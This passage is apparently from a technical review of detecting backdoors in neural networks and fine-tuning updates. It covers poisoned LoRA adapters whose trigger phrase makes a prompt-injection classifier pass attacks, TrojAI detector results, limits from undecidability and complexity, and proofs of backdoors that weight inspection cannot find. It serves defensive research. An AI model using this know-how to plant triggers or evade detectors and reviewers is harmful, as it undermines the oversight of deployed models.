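Lelle (2026) found in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that a single number could separate clean from poisoned adapters. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a classifier for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. In the poisoned adapters, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made the classifier label an attack as harmless.

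Each adapter changed 196 matrices in the attention and feedforward layers. For each matrix, Lelle divided the norm of the update by the square root of the number of entries. The standard deviation of these 196 values ranged from 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ for four clean adapters, and from 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ for 30 poisoned ones.

The separation is perfect, but the gap is narrow. The paper describes the gap as about ten times the spread of the clean values, but by its own figures the gap is 0.010 and the spread is 0.028, so the gap is about a third of the spread. The separation is still unlikely to be due to chance. A feature with no information would have a 1 in 46,376 chance of ranking four particular adapters below the other 30, and the study tried only 19 features.

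In the experiments of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, however, the norm was the weakest of the five statistics. Used alone, it had an average AUROC of 0.57 to 0.61, depending on the base model. Energy concentration reached 0.75 to 0.83 and kurtosis 0.79 to 0.98.

Lelle's feature measures how much the norm varies between matrices, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues look at the norm of one matrix at a time. For example, norms of 2 and 2 have the same average as norms of 1 and 3, but only the second pair varies. Lelle's feature also includes the feedforward matrices, where poisoning increased the average norm by 1.9% to 2.9%. The increase was 0.4% to 1.4% in the attention matrices, which are the only ones the other detector uses.

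Lelle's closest equivalent to the weak feature is the average norm over all the attention matrices, which had an AUROC of 0.90. The clean adapters probably explain much of the remaining difference. Lelle's four differed only in their random seeds, so a 1% increase could stand out. The other study's clean adapters came from eight datasets, and ordinary differences between tasks could easily hide such a small change. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

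Lelle's experiments with rank show that the training recipe strongly affects the measure. Poisoning raised the standard deviation of the norms by about 4%, while doubling the rank of a clean adapter from 16 to 32 raised it by about 20%. With the threshold set at rank 16, the detector missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. A reviewer can look up the rank in the adapter's configuration file and use a different threshold for each rank. But the file may not record the learning rate, the number of steps or the data, which might also affect the norms.

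The feature also failed on Qwen 2.5 7B, a larger model from the same family. Its AUROC fell to 0.65 because changing the random seed moved the value more than poisoning did. The best of the 19 features caught only nine of 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. On Llama 3.2 1B, the original feature had an AUROC of 0.56, while the average norm and three other features separated the classes perfectly, but that test included only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A feature with no information would separate six such adapters perfectly, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time, so one or two perfect separations among 19 features would be unsurprising.

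Lelle found that the average spectral entropy of the feedforward matrices was lower in poisoned adapters, which indicates that their updates were more concentrated in a few directions. This measure had an AUROC of 0.92. Several other measures of concentration were close to useless, and Lelle says the results "decisively" reject the idea that backdoors concentrate an update in a few directions. But the two studies agree on this point more than their conclusions suggest.

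The size of a change was also a poor guide to its importance. Poisoning increased the norm most in the gate projection, a type of feedforward matrix. But the down projection, another type, mattered more when Lelle ran a poisoned model and replaced some of its internal values with those of a clean model. Replacing the down projection's outputs in four neighbouring layers cut the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 3%. The lowest rate achieved with the gate projection was 10%.

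### Lessons from TrojAI

The largest test of such detectors so far is TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. ("Trojan" is another word for backdoor.) Teams developed detectors for a series of challenge rounds, and the organisers tested them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for image classifiers, language models, malware detectors and agents that play simple games.

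One team used statistics of the weights, much like the five above, and got AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.99 in seven rounds. Another team fitted a linear classifier directly to the weights. Its AUROC was 1.00 on one set of game-playing agents but only 0.52 on object detectors, where the best competing method reached 0.93.

Scores could also be misleading as probabilities. The programme measured this with cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and answering "50%" for every model gives 0.69. In one malware round, a detector based on weight statistics had an AUROC of 0.72, so it ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, which is worse than answering "50%" every time.

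Sorting the entries of each matrix by size removes the effect of neuron order. This raised the linear classifier's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 for a set of fine-tuned ResNet image classifiers. Networks fine-tuned from the same base probably keep their neurons in the same positions, so the position of a weight is informative and sorting discards that information. Adapters for one base model have the same advantage, so these results are encouraging for them.

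Reese and colleagues, however, report that weight analysis worked best on small models with a set of reference models for comparison, and became much less effective on large ones. Many detectors overfitted to a particular round and were very sensitive to the learning rate and number of training passes used for the models they examined. Lelle's results show the same kind of dependence.

Detectors could also fail on weaker backdoors. In a language-model round of the contest, which didn't restrict teams to weight analysis, four teams' top detectors all had an AUROC of 1.0 on the official test set, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers then tried them on a small set of models with less reliable triggers, and in the worst case performance fell roughly to chance. In an earlier question-answering round, the median detector's AUROC fell by less than 0.05 on the same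 kind of test.

False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme, partly because of "natural trojans". A model can learn an accidental shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit it like a deliberate trigger. Flagging such a model counts as a false alarm because nobody planted a backdoor, though a safety reviewer might still want to know about the shortcut.

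### What a perfect score establishes

A detector that misses none of 50 poisoned adapters may still have a miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in 50 independent tests is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%, so the test rules out higher miss rates with 95% confidence. The same calculation for the 50 clean adapters gives the same upper limit on the false alarm rate.

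If a hub had 100,000 adapters, 100 of them poisoned, and both error rates were at their upper limits, the detector would flag 94 poisoned adapters and, at a false-alarm rate of 5.8%, about 5,800 clean ones. Fewer than one flagged adapter in 60 would be poisoned. The detector would still be useful, because reviewers would have to examine about 5,900 adapters instead of 100,000, but they couldn't delete everything it flagged without checking.

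The true error rates may be far lower, but showing this would take many more tests. The researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms to establish with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alarms in this hub, roughly one for each poisoned adapter.

PADBench is much larger, but its 13,300 adapters belong to many separate experiments. In the experiment that varied the amount of training data, the 80:20 split leaves 100 adapters for testing. If half of them are clean, a perfect score gives the same 5.8% limit.

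Lelle's perfect separation is even weaker evidence about false alarms. The threshold is the highest value among the four clean adapters, so those four can't also be used to test it. A fifth clean adapter from the same recipe would have a one-in-five chance of scoring highest and triggering a false alarm. At that rate, a hub with 100,000 clean adapters would have 20,000 false alarms.

Like the 1% limit in the previous section, these limits hold only if new adapters come from the same population as the test adapters. PEFTGuard's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% when only the type of trigger changed, a much larger drop than the 5.8% limit would suggest. A better estimate would require a random sample of adapters from the hub, but someone would first have to find out which ones contain backdoors.

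### Attackers who know about the detector

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume a non-adaptive attacker, who trains a backdoored adapter in the usual way and uploads it without considering the detector. Under that assumption, the detector's error rate on ordinary backdoored adapters is a reasonable guide to how often the attacker will succeed.

Testing a classifier on ordinary backdoored adapters, however many, gives little evidence of how well it would catch an adaptive attacker, who aims for a low score. When Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard against adaptive attackers, some adapters evaded detection, but this usually weakened the backdoor or reduced normal performance.

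Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a similar trade-off for their detector but haven't measured it. A guarantee would require proof that every effective backdoor changes the features enough to trigger the detector. No such proof exists for any of these detectors, and cryptographic results rule out any efficient detector for some specially constructed backdoors.

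## What undecidability and complexity results rule out

Each method described so far sometimes fails. Verifiers run out of time, certified regions reject harmless updates, and classifiers make mistakes. Several papers argue that some failure is unavoidable because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is safe. Most of their theorems are correct, but they cover less than the papers' titles suggest.

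### Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case after finitely many steps. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program H existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs H on the second program's own code, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "loops forever", so H's answer about the second program would be wrong.

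Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost every question about behaviour. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if it holds for some programs and not for others.

The proof turns any checker for such a property P into a solution to the halting problem. Take a program that never answers, whatever the input, and assume that it lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works for the property of lacking P.) Let Q be any program that has P. To find out whether a program M stops on input w, write a new program N that does the following on any input x:

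1. Run M on w, ignoring x.
2. If M stops, run Q on x and return the result.

If M stops on w, then N computes the same function as Q and has P. If M never stops, N never produces an output and lacks P. An algorithm that decides whether N has P would therefore also decide whether M stops on w, which no algorithm can do in general.

### The argument about AI alignment

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies Rice's theorem to AI. It assumes that a judge already exists, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input. The judge must accept at least one output for every input and reject at least one output for some input, so some models are aligned and others aren't. Since an AI model is a program,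 Rice's theorem implies that no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned.

They also describe a model that would defeat any proposed verifier. The model contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model returns an unacceptable output, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it returns an acceptable one.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. A modification rule takes a program's code and returns the code of its successor. The theorem applies to rules that make at least one safe program unsafe and whose effect depends only on what the program computes. A program that never answers counts as unsafe, both before and after the change. For any such rule, no algorithm can decide for every program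 whether the change preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps the same status after the change".

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe after it is changed. This doesn't follow, and an example in the paper contradicts it. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule for changing programs produces a successor that answers no input except possibly 0. The successor of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm can predict the result correctly by always answering "unsafe".

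For some rules for modifying a program, no algorithm can always predict whether a safe program will stay safe. Suppose a program is safe if it returns 0 on input 0, and the rule makes the successor treat input 0 as if it were input 1. Predicting whether the successor is safe then requires knowing whether the original program returns 0 on input 1, which is undecidable in general.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour stops changing. This conclusion depends on allowing every modification. Within a locally invariant domain, updates can change the function a network computes while every version still meets the specification.

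### What these theorems leave open

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to structural properties, such as the norm or rank of an update. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, an algorithm can easily decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

The theorem also rules out only a single method that is right about every program. Many individual programs have easy proofs, as the toy network does. Others are short and readable, but nobody knows whether they are safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. Testing can't settle this, because the conjecture holds for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸.

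A sound method that sometimes answers "unknown" doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem either. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound method for certifying safe programs must miss some of them, and shows how to construct a safe program that a given method misses. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound method can't certify this program, because the program would then find the certificate and perform the forbidden action. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but uncertified. It is only slightly longer than the code that checks the certificates.

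All these proofs rely on programs that can run for an unlimited time. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. Melo and colleagues point out that if the network's input has L bits, a reviewer could run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. Alignment with a given judge is therefore decidable for a fixed network with inputs of limited length.

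Gumbau Mezquita replies that this works for one finite system at a time but not for all finite systems at once. The reply relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can list every logical statement that is true in all finite structures. This limit would matter for a guarantee covering machines of every possible size, but a reviewer of a particular update only has to check one network of known size.

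### Agents with memory and tools

Running a model in a loop, as an agent does, brings it closer to the setting of Rice's theorem. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision can't carry out every computation, even if it writes out intermediate steps. Because its numbers have a fixed number of digits, its position encodings eventually repeat and small attention weights round to zero, so it can't do arithmetic correctly on inputs of every length. The paper also proves that an agent built from such transformers can reproduce any computation if it has an external memory and simple tools. Questions such as whether an agent will ever delete a file are therefore undecidable in general for agents of this kind.

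Real agents have finite memory, which makes these questions decidable in principle. A program with m bits of state, including its position in the code, can be in at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs for 2ᵐ steps without a violation, it has repeated a state and will repeat the same steps forever. But running it for that long is impractical, since even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of Melo and colleagues' paper, suggests limiting the number of steps an agent can run. An agent that must stop after T steps is easy to check on one input, because the reviewer can run it in a sandbox for T steps. Pérez-Acle shows that a check that is always much faster than running the program must sometimes make a mistake or return "unknown". This is because a program can run the checker on its own code and, if the checker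 finishes well within the limit, do the opposite of what it predicts.

### Decidable does not mean feasible

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens. A computer that tested a billion billion prompts per second would need about 10⁷⁶ seconds to test them all. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

A proof can avoid this enumeration. In the usual 32-bit number format, there are about a billion values between 0 and 1, so the toy network has about 10¹⁸ possible pairs of inputs. The proof that splits on whether x1 ≥ x2 covers all of them in two cases. Complexity theory asks whether such a shortcut exists for every network. These are the main results for the systems in this section:

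| System | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Does any input in the set violate the specification? | NP-complete |
| Two ReLU networks | Do they agree on every input in the set? | coNP-complete |
| Transformer with hard attention | Does it accept any text? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Transformer with softmax attention and unlimited precision | Does it accept any text? | Undecidable |

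### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a network violates its specification is in NP, because the evidence is a violating input and checking it takes one run of the network. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore provide one for every problem in NP, and most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists.

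A small construction shows how a network can encode a hard problem. Take a list of k conditions such as "a or b or not c", in which each variable is true or false. Finding out whether any assignment makes every condition true is a standard NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. Now let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true, and let the network compute:

- a score for each condition, here 1 − ReLU(c − a − b), which is 0 when a = b = 0 and c = 1, and 1 for every other true-or-false assignment
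- a penalty for each variable, x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between

The output y is the sum of the scores minus the sum of the penalties. No score can exceed 1, so y reaches k only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every condition is true. The specification "y is always less than k" therefore holds exactly when the conditions have no solution. A verifier that was fast and correct for every ReLU network could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

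The opposite problem, proving that no violation exists, is coNP-complete. An unsafe network always has a short counterexample, but unless NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt, some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any proof system. Even an honest supplier with unlimited computing power couldn't provide a short proof for those networks.

Comparing two networks is as hard in the worst case as verifying one. Earlier work had shown that ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same for Top-1 equivalence. The hardness of ε-equivalence follows from a simple case. If the base model always outputs 0, the two networks agree to within ε exactly when the updated network's output stays between −ε and ε, which is an ordinary verification problem for the updated network.

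### Why transformers can be harder still

A transformer "accepts" a text if the text makes the model's final score positive. Researchers often study whether a transformer accepts at least one text. If a positive score stands for a forbidden output, the model is safe only if it accepts none.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers with hard attention, in which each position takes information from only the highest-scoring position instead of a weighted average. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows at most exponentially with the size of the problem, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an EXPSPACE-complete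 problem, and the proof of this doesn't rely on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

The difficulty arises because the shortest text that a small transformer accepts can be extremely long. One such transformer accepts only texts made of numbered blocks that count from 0000 to 1111. It uses attention to compare each block with the one before it and check that the number has gone up by one. With n binary digits, an accepted text needs 2ⁿ blocks, but the transformer's size grows only polynomially with n.

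In the full construction, each such sequence is one row of a grid. Attention also links each block to the block with the same number in the previous row, so the transformer can check that each row follows from the one before it. The rows can then record every step of a counter with 2ⁿ binary digits. The shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which for n = 10 is more than 10³⁰⁸.

Nobody could submit a text of that length. If the model has a maximum input length and that length counts towards the size of the problem, a violating input is again short enough to serve as evidence, and the problem is back in NP. The EXPSPACE result matters for guarantees that cover texts of any length. For a deployed model with a context limit, the problem is as hard as other NP-complete problems, which is less difficult but still serious.

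Some restrictions also help. If each position can attend only to earlier ones, and ties always go to the leftmost position, the problem is in NEXP, which is contained in EXPSPACE. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that can't encode such large counters and may be easier to verify.

### Undecidability for softmax attention

The problem is undecidable even for very simple transformers if their precision is unlimited. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proved this for a four-layer design that relies on position encodings. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved it for softmax attention with only two attention layers and no position encodings or masking.

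The transformer uses the number of times each token appears as the value of a variable in an equation. For example, in x² − 2y² − 1 = 0, x is the number of a's and y is the number of b's. With an end marker, the five-token text "aaabb" has six positions. When all attention scores are equal, softmax gives every position the same weight, so attention computes plain averages, which are 3/6 for a, 2/6 for b and 1/6 for the end marker.

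To square 3/6, the transformer keeps the value 3/6 at the three positions that hold an a, sets it to 0 at the other three, and averages again. This gives (3 × 3/6)/6 = 9/36. In the same way, y² becomes 4/36 and the constant 1 becomes 1/36. Since 9/36 − 2 × 4/36 − 1/36 = 0, the transformer accepts the text.

A transformer built for a particular polynomial equation accepts at least one text exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers (zero included). Yuri Matiyasevich showed, when he settled Hilbert's tenth problem, that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether such a solution exists. Two attention layers are enough because any such equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic equations.

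But the fractions need more digits as the text gets longer. In a fixed number format, 1/(n + 1) eventually rounds to zero and the construction fails. The theorem therefore doesn't show that safety is undecidable for a stored 16-bit model with a context limit.

### A small update is no easier in the worst case

In the worst case, starting from a verified base model and allowing only small changes doesn't avoid this difficulty.

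Let g be any ReLU network with one output, and add a final layer with a single weight θ, so that the whole network computes θ × g(x). In the base model, θ = 0, so the output is always 0, which is easy to verify. The update sets θ to 1, so the network computes g(x). This update has one nonzero entry, norm 1 and rank 1.

Verifying a one-weight update to a verified model is as hard in the worst case as verifying a whole network. Any network g can be turned into a base model θ·g(x) with θ = 0, which always outputs 0 and so meets any specification that permits that output. Changing θ to 1 restores g, so the update is safe exactly when g meets the specification. A polynomial-time method for checking one-weight updates would therefore solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

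A tighter limit on the norm doesn't change this. If the network computes 1,000 × θ × g(x), raising θ from 0 to 0.001 has the same effect, and the norm of the update is only 0.001. A proof that the base model is safe doesn't help either, because it doesn't constrain g.

In the same example, certifying a region in advance is still hard unless the region is small. Suppose the output must stay between −1 and 1, and bound propagation shows only that g lies between −50 and 50. The reviewer can then allow θ to range from −0.02 to 0.02. Allowing θ = 1 requires a proof that g itself stays between −1 and 1.

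This argument needs a base model that already contains g. A reviewer might notice a large block of weights disabled by a zero, though an attacker who built the base model could disguise it, for example by making two copies of g cancel out. If the base model comes from a trusted developer, the supplier of an update can't plant anything in it. The theorem then doesn't establish how hard it is to verify updates to that particular model, which could be easier or nearly as hard.

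### Worst cases and typical cases

Many networks are much easier to verify than the theorems might suggest. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but existing verifiers solved every collision-avoidance problem in the 2026 competition. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that a short test run usually gave the right answer, and that the cases that defeat a gatekeeper are adversarial, not typical. This is weak evidence about trained networks, which are very different from random programs, but it shows that an undecidable problem can have mostly easy cases.

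*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) accepts that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but argues that worst cases are still the right standard for general guarantees, which must hold in rare and difficult conditions too. This argument is strongest when the supplier may be malicious, because an attacker can choose a hard case.

However, a reviewer doesn't have to approve every safe update. If a sound verifier runs out of time, the reviewer can reject the update and ask for one that is easier to verify. An attacker who makes an update hard to analyse then only gets it rejected. Pérez-Acle similarly argues that gatekeepers need a checkable list that includes every program they must admit and none that they must refuse, and that it doesn't matter which other programs are on it. Honest suppliers will also have safe updates rejected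 if they are hard to verify. For large language models, that would currently mean rejecting almost every update, since verifiers can't yet prove useful properties of whole models.

### Making the property hold by design

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build models whose safety follows from their architecture, instead of trying to verify arbitrary models afterwards. For example, lowering one weight in the toy network to 0.9 violates its specification, y ≥ 0. If the developer adds a final ReLU, the network returns ReLU(y), which can't be negative whatever the weights are. A one-line proof then covers every possible update, provided the reviewer confirms with a structural check that the final ReLU is still there.

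Their general version of this idea is a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any unacceptable output with a fixed acceptable one. This works for any model that always stops and requires no analysis of the weights.

They also propose building larger systems from parts proven to have a property, using only operations that preserve it. For example, if two networks never return a negative number, neither does their sum or their maximum. Their difference might be negative, so a developer who used subtraction would need a separate proof. Starting from a few parts and permitted operations, a developer can build an unlimited number of systems that all have the property.

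The guarantee's value depends on the property chosen. A network that always returns 0 also satisfies y ≥ 0, so a bad update could make the toy network useless without violating the specification. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that replacing rejected outputs can reduce accuracy too, and they regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty. The guarantee may also not hold for an agent, because the judge checks outputs one at a time and a series of acceptable outputs can produce an unacceptable result.

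## Backdoors that cannot be found by inspecting weights

Several papers prove that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection of the weights will reveal. NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't rule out that the updates people actually submit are easier to check. These proofs instead rely on problems that seem hard in typical cases too. Cryptographers have long studied such problems because an encryption scheme is useful only if almost every randomly chosen key is hard to break.

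### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines undetectable backdoors for a setting in which a malicious trainer produces a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. The backdoor is undetectable if an inspector can't tell this classifier from one an honest trainer would have produced.

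A claim that a backdoor is undetectable is stronger when the inspector can see more of the model. Black-box undetectability assumes the inspector can only run the model on chosen inputs, while white-box undetectability assumes the inspector also has the architecture and every weight.

Whether a backdoor can be detected also depends on the inspector's computing power. Backdoored and honest models are computationally indistinguishable if every inspection method that runs in polynomial time flags both at almost the same rate. They are statistically indistinguishable if this holds for every method, however long it takes. The largest possible gap between the two rates, across all methods, is the total variation distance. If it is 0.01, a method that flags 90% of backdoored models must also flag at least 89% of honest ones.

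These definitions compare two ways of producing models rather than two particular model files, so every theorem of this kind assumes something about what an honest trainer would have done.

### The 2022 theorems

A theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that any classifier can be given a backdoor that is undetectable in black-box tests, assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Without the backdoor key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ by querying the models. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the network's extra components, so the theorem doesn't rule out detection by a static check.

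"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also proves white-box undetectability for two types of network with one hidden layer of random weights. For the type with cosine activations, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. The security of much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers rests on the same kind of assumption. For the type with ReLU activations, the proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that it is hard to detect whether random-looking data vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

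In the cosine case, the malicious trainer follows the honest procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof rules out every efficient method of detecting the backdoor, including ones not yet invented, even if the inspector has the data and those random numbers.

Undetectable backdoors can force a sound and efficient verifier to be incomplete, meaning that it rejects models that are safe. Suppose that an ideal training method always produces classifiers whose answers stay the same under small changes to the input, and that a malicious trainer can produce imitations that lack this property but that no efficient test can detect. A sound verifier must reject every imitation. If the verifier is also efficient, it must reject almost every honest classifier too, because otherwise its verdicts would distinguish the two. The argument does not apply to a verifier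 that takes exponential time.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, if honest developers obfuscate their networks before release. Developers might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program without changing its behaviour, so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

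The obfuscated backdoor is harder for outsiders to copy than the white-box backdoors of 2022. Anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can work out the key to a 2022 backdoor, but even many such pairs don't help an observer make a new altered input for the obfuscated version.

The weak point is the assumption that honest developers would release obfuscated networks. Developers don't normally do this, and known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too inefficient for practical use. A reviewer could therefore refuse obfuscated networks.

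### A backdoor that survives unlimited inspection

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove statistical undetectability for deep networks, even when every weight is visible. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer is a frozen matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers. It compresses n input values into a smaller number, m.
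- The later layers preserve distances within bounds, so they can neither stretch nor shrink the gap between two vectors too much. Training can otherwise change them freely.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

With this backdoor, the trainer knows a secret pattern that can be added to any input to change it greatly while leaving the output almost the same. A system that compares images, for example, could count two different pictures as a match. The backdoors of 2022 do the opposite, making nearby inputs produce different answers.

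The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most of order √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With n = 1,000,000 input values and m = 1,000, √(m/n) is about 0.03.

Bogdanov and colleagues also show that this bound is nearly tight, using a test that adds up the squares of the entries in the first layer. In the same example, the sum averages a billion for honest networks and about 1,000 less for backdoored ones, with a standard deviation of about 45,000. A threshold halfway between the averages would flag about 50.4% of backdoored networks and 49.6% of honest ones. No other test can improve on this one by more than a logarithmic factor.

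This part of the theorem needs no cryptographic assumption. The theorem assumes that lattice problems are hard in order to show that nobody without the secret can efficiently find inputs that collide nearly as closely. The trainer's advantage over everyone else grows exponentially with n/m. With the 2022 cosine backdoor, by contrast, people without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples.

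In one experiment on a single layer with n = 100 and m = 30, the secret pattern produced an output of length 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best of three search algorithms reached a length of 0.13. However, this backdoor was stronger than the theorem allows at that size, so the statistical guarantee doesn't cover it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it may still be computationally undetectable, but haven't proved this.

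The three conditions exclude most networks in use. Ordinary ReLU can reduce the distance between two vectors to zero, so the theorem uses a "leaky" version that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. A typical classifier also breaks the second condition when its later layers compress many values into a few class scores.

For this reason, the backdoor demonstration uses a model that turns pictures of clothing into vectors. Its first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 values. Since √(256/784) is about 0.57, the theorem gives little information about whether the backdoor can be detected in a network this size.

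### The weights do not record what the trainer knows

The distance bound implies that almost every honest network contains colliding inputs too. Under the bound, any property determined by a network's weights is almost equally likely to hold for honest and backdoored networks. Containing a collision is such a property, and every backdoored network has it.

An inspector with unlimited time could find a collision by exhaustive search, but the same search would also find one in an honestly trained network. A malicious trainer, unlike an honest one, already knows where a collision is, and the weights don't record this knowledge, so either trainer could have produced the same file.

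Whoever trained these networks, a sound verifier would correctly refuse to certify that distant inputs never collide. A reviewer might settle for the weaker claim that nobody can exploit the collisions, but no calculation on the weights can establish this, because it depends partly on what the trainer knows. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove they trained a model by revealing a collision, but a trainer has no comparable way to prove that they don't know one.

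The missing evidence has to come from the training process. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the client could supply the random numbers used in training, or that several servers, only one of which needs to be honest, could generate them jointly. The trainer would also prove that the training followed the agreed procedure. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach also works better when the supplier only provides computing power than when it is hired to decide how to train the model.

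### Whether the theorems apply to updates

The inspector in these theorems has neither a trusted base model nor a visible weight difference, but a reviewer of an update may have both. The sources prove only one result for this setting, a theorem about pre-trained image classifiers, so most of what follows is inference.

The attacks on random layers require the attacker to control the random numbers in those layers. If a trusted developer chose the first layer and the update doesn't change it, the supplier could not have planted this type of backdoor. The reviewer can confirm that the first layer is unchanged by comparing it before and after the update.

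LoRA introduces new random numbers, because training usually starts the thin matrix A from random values that the supplier picks. A malicious supplier might choose an A that almost ignores some secret pattern. The adapter would then treat two distant inputs that differ by that pattern almost alike. But the layer computes Wx + BAx, and the trusted Wx would normally make its outputs for the two inputs differ.

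An untrusted base model may already contain a backdoor. In the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, the first layer maps two inputs to almost identical outputs. An update to later layers can't separate them unless it makes those layers extremely sensitive to small differences. The backdoor would therefore survive most honest fine-tuning, and inspecting the update would reveal nothing about it.

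Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study the case closest to a model update. They plant a backdoor in the final layers of a pre-trained image classifier and compare the result with a backdoor-free version, which is the same classifier with random noise added to the same weights. The noise is small enough to leave nearly all the classifier's answers unchanged. If sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient method can reliably tell the two versions apart once the layers are wide enough, even if it has the base weights. So having a trusted base model and seeing how its weights changed is not by itself enough to detect a backdoor.

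Honest suppliers don't normally submit random noise, so a reviewer can reject any update that looks like noise without losing anything useful. Choudhary and colleagues argue that what suppliers normally submit doesn't matter, because the noisy model behaves like the base model and a correct detector must therefore call it clean. That is true of a detector that has to be right about every clean model, but a reviewer doesn't have to meet that standard.

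In the experiments on CIFAR-10, the backdoor lowered the average accuracy of a ResNet-18 classifier from 86.8% to 78.3%, while noise alone left it at 86.8%. The theorem doesn't predict this difference, and a simple accuracy test would usually distinguish the two models, so the theorem is a poor guide to networks of this size. The backdoor in a vision transformer was much harder to notice this way, since accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

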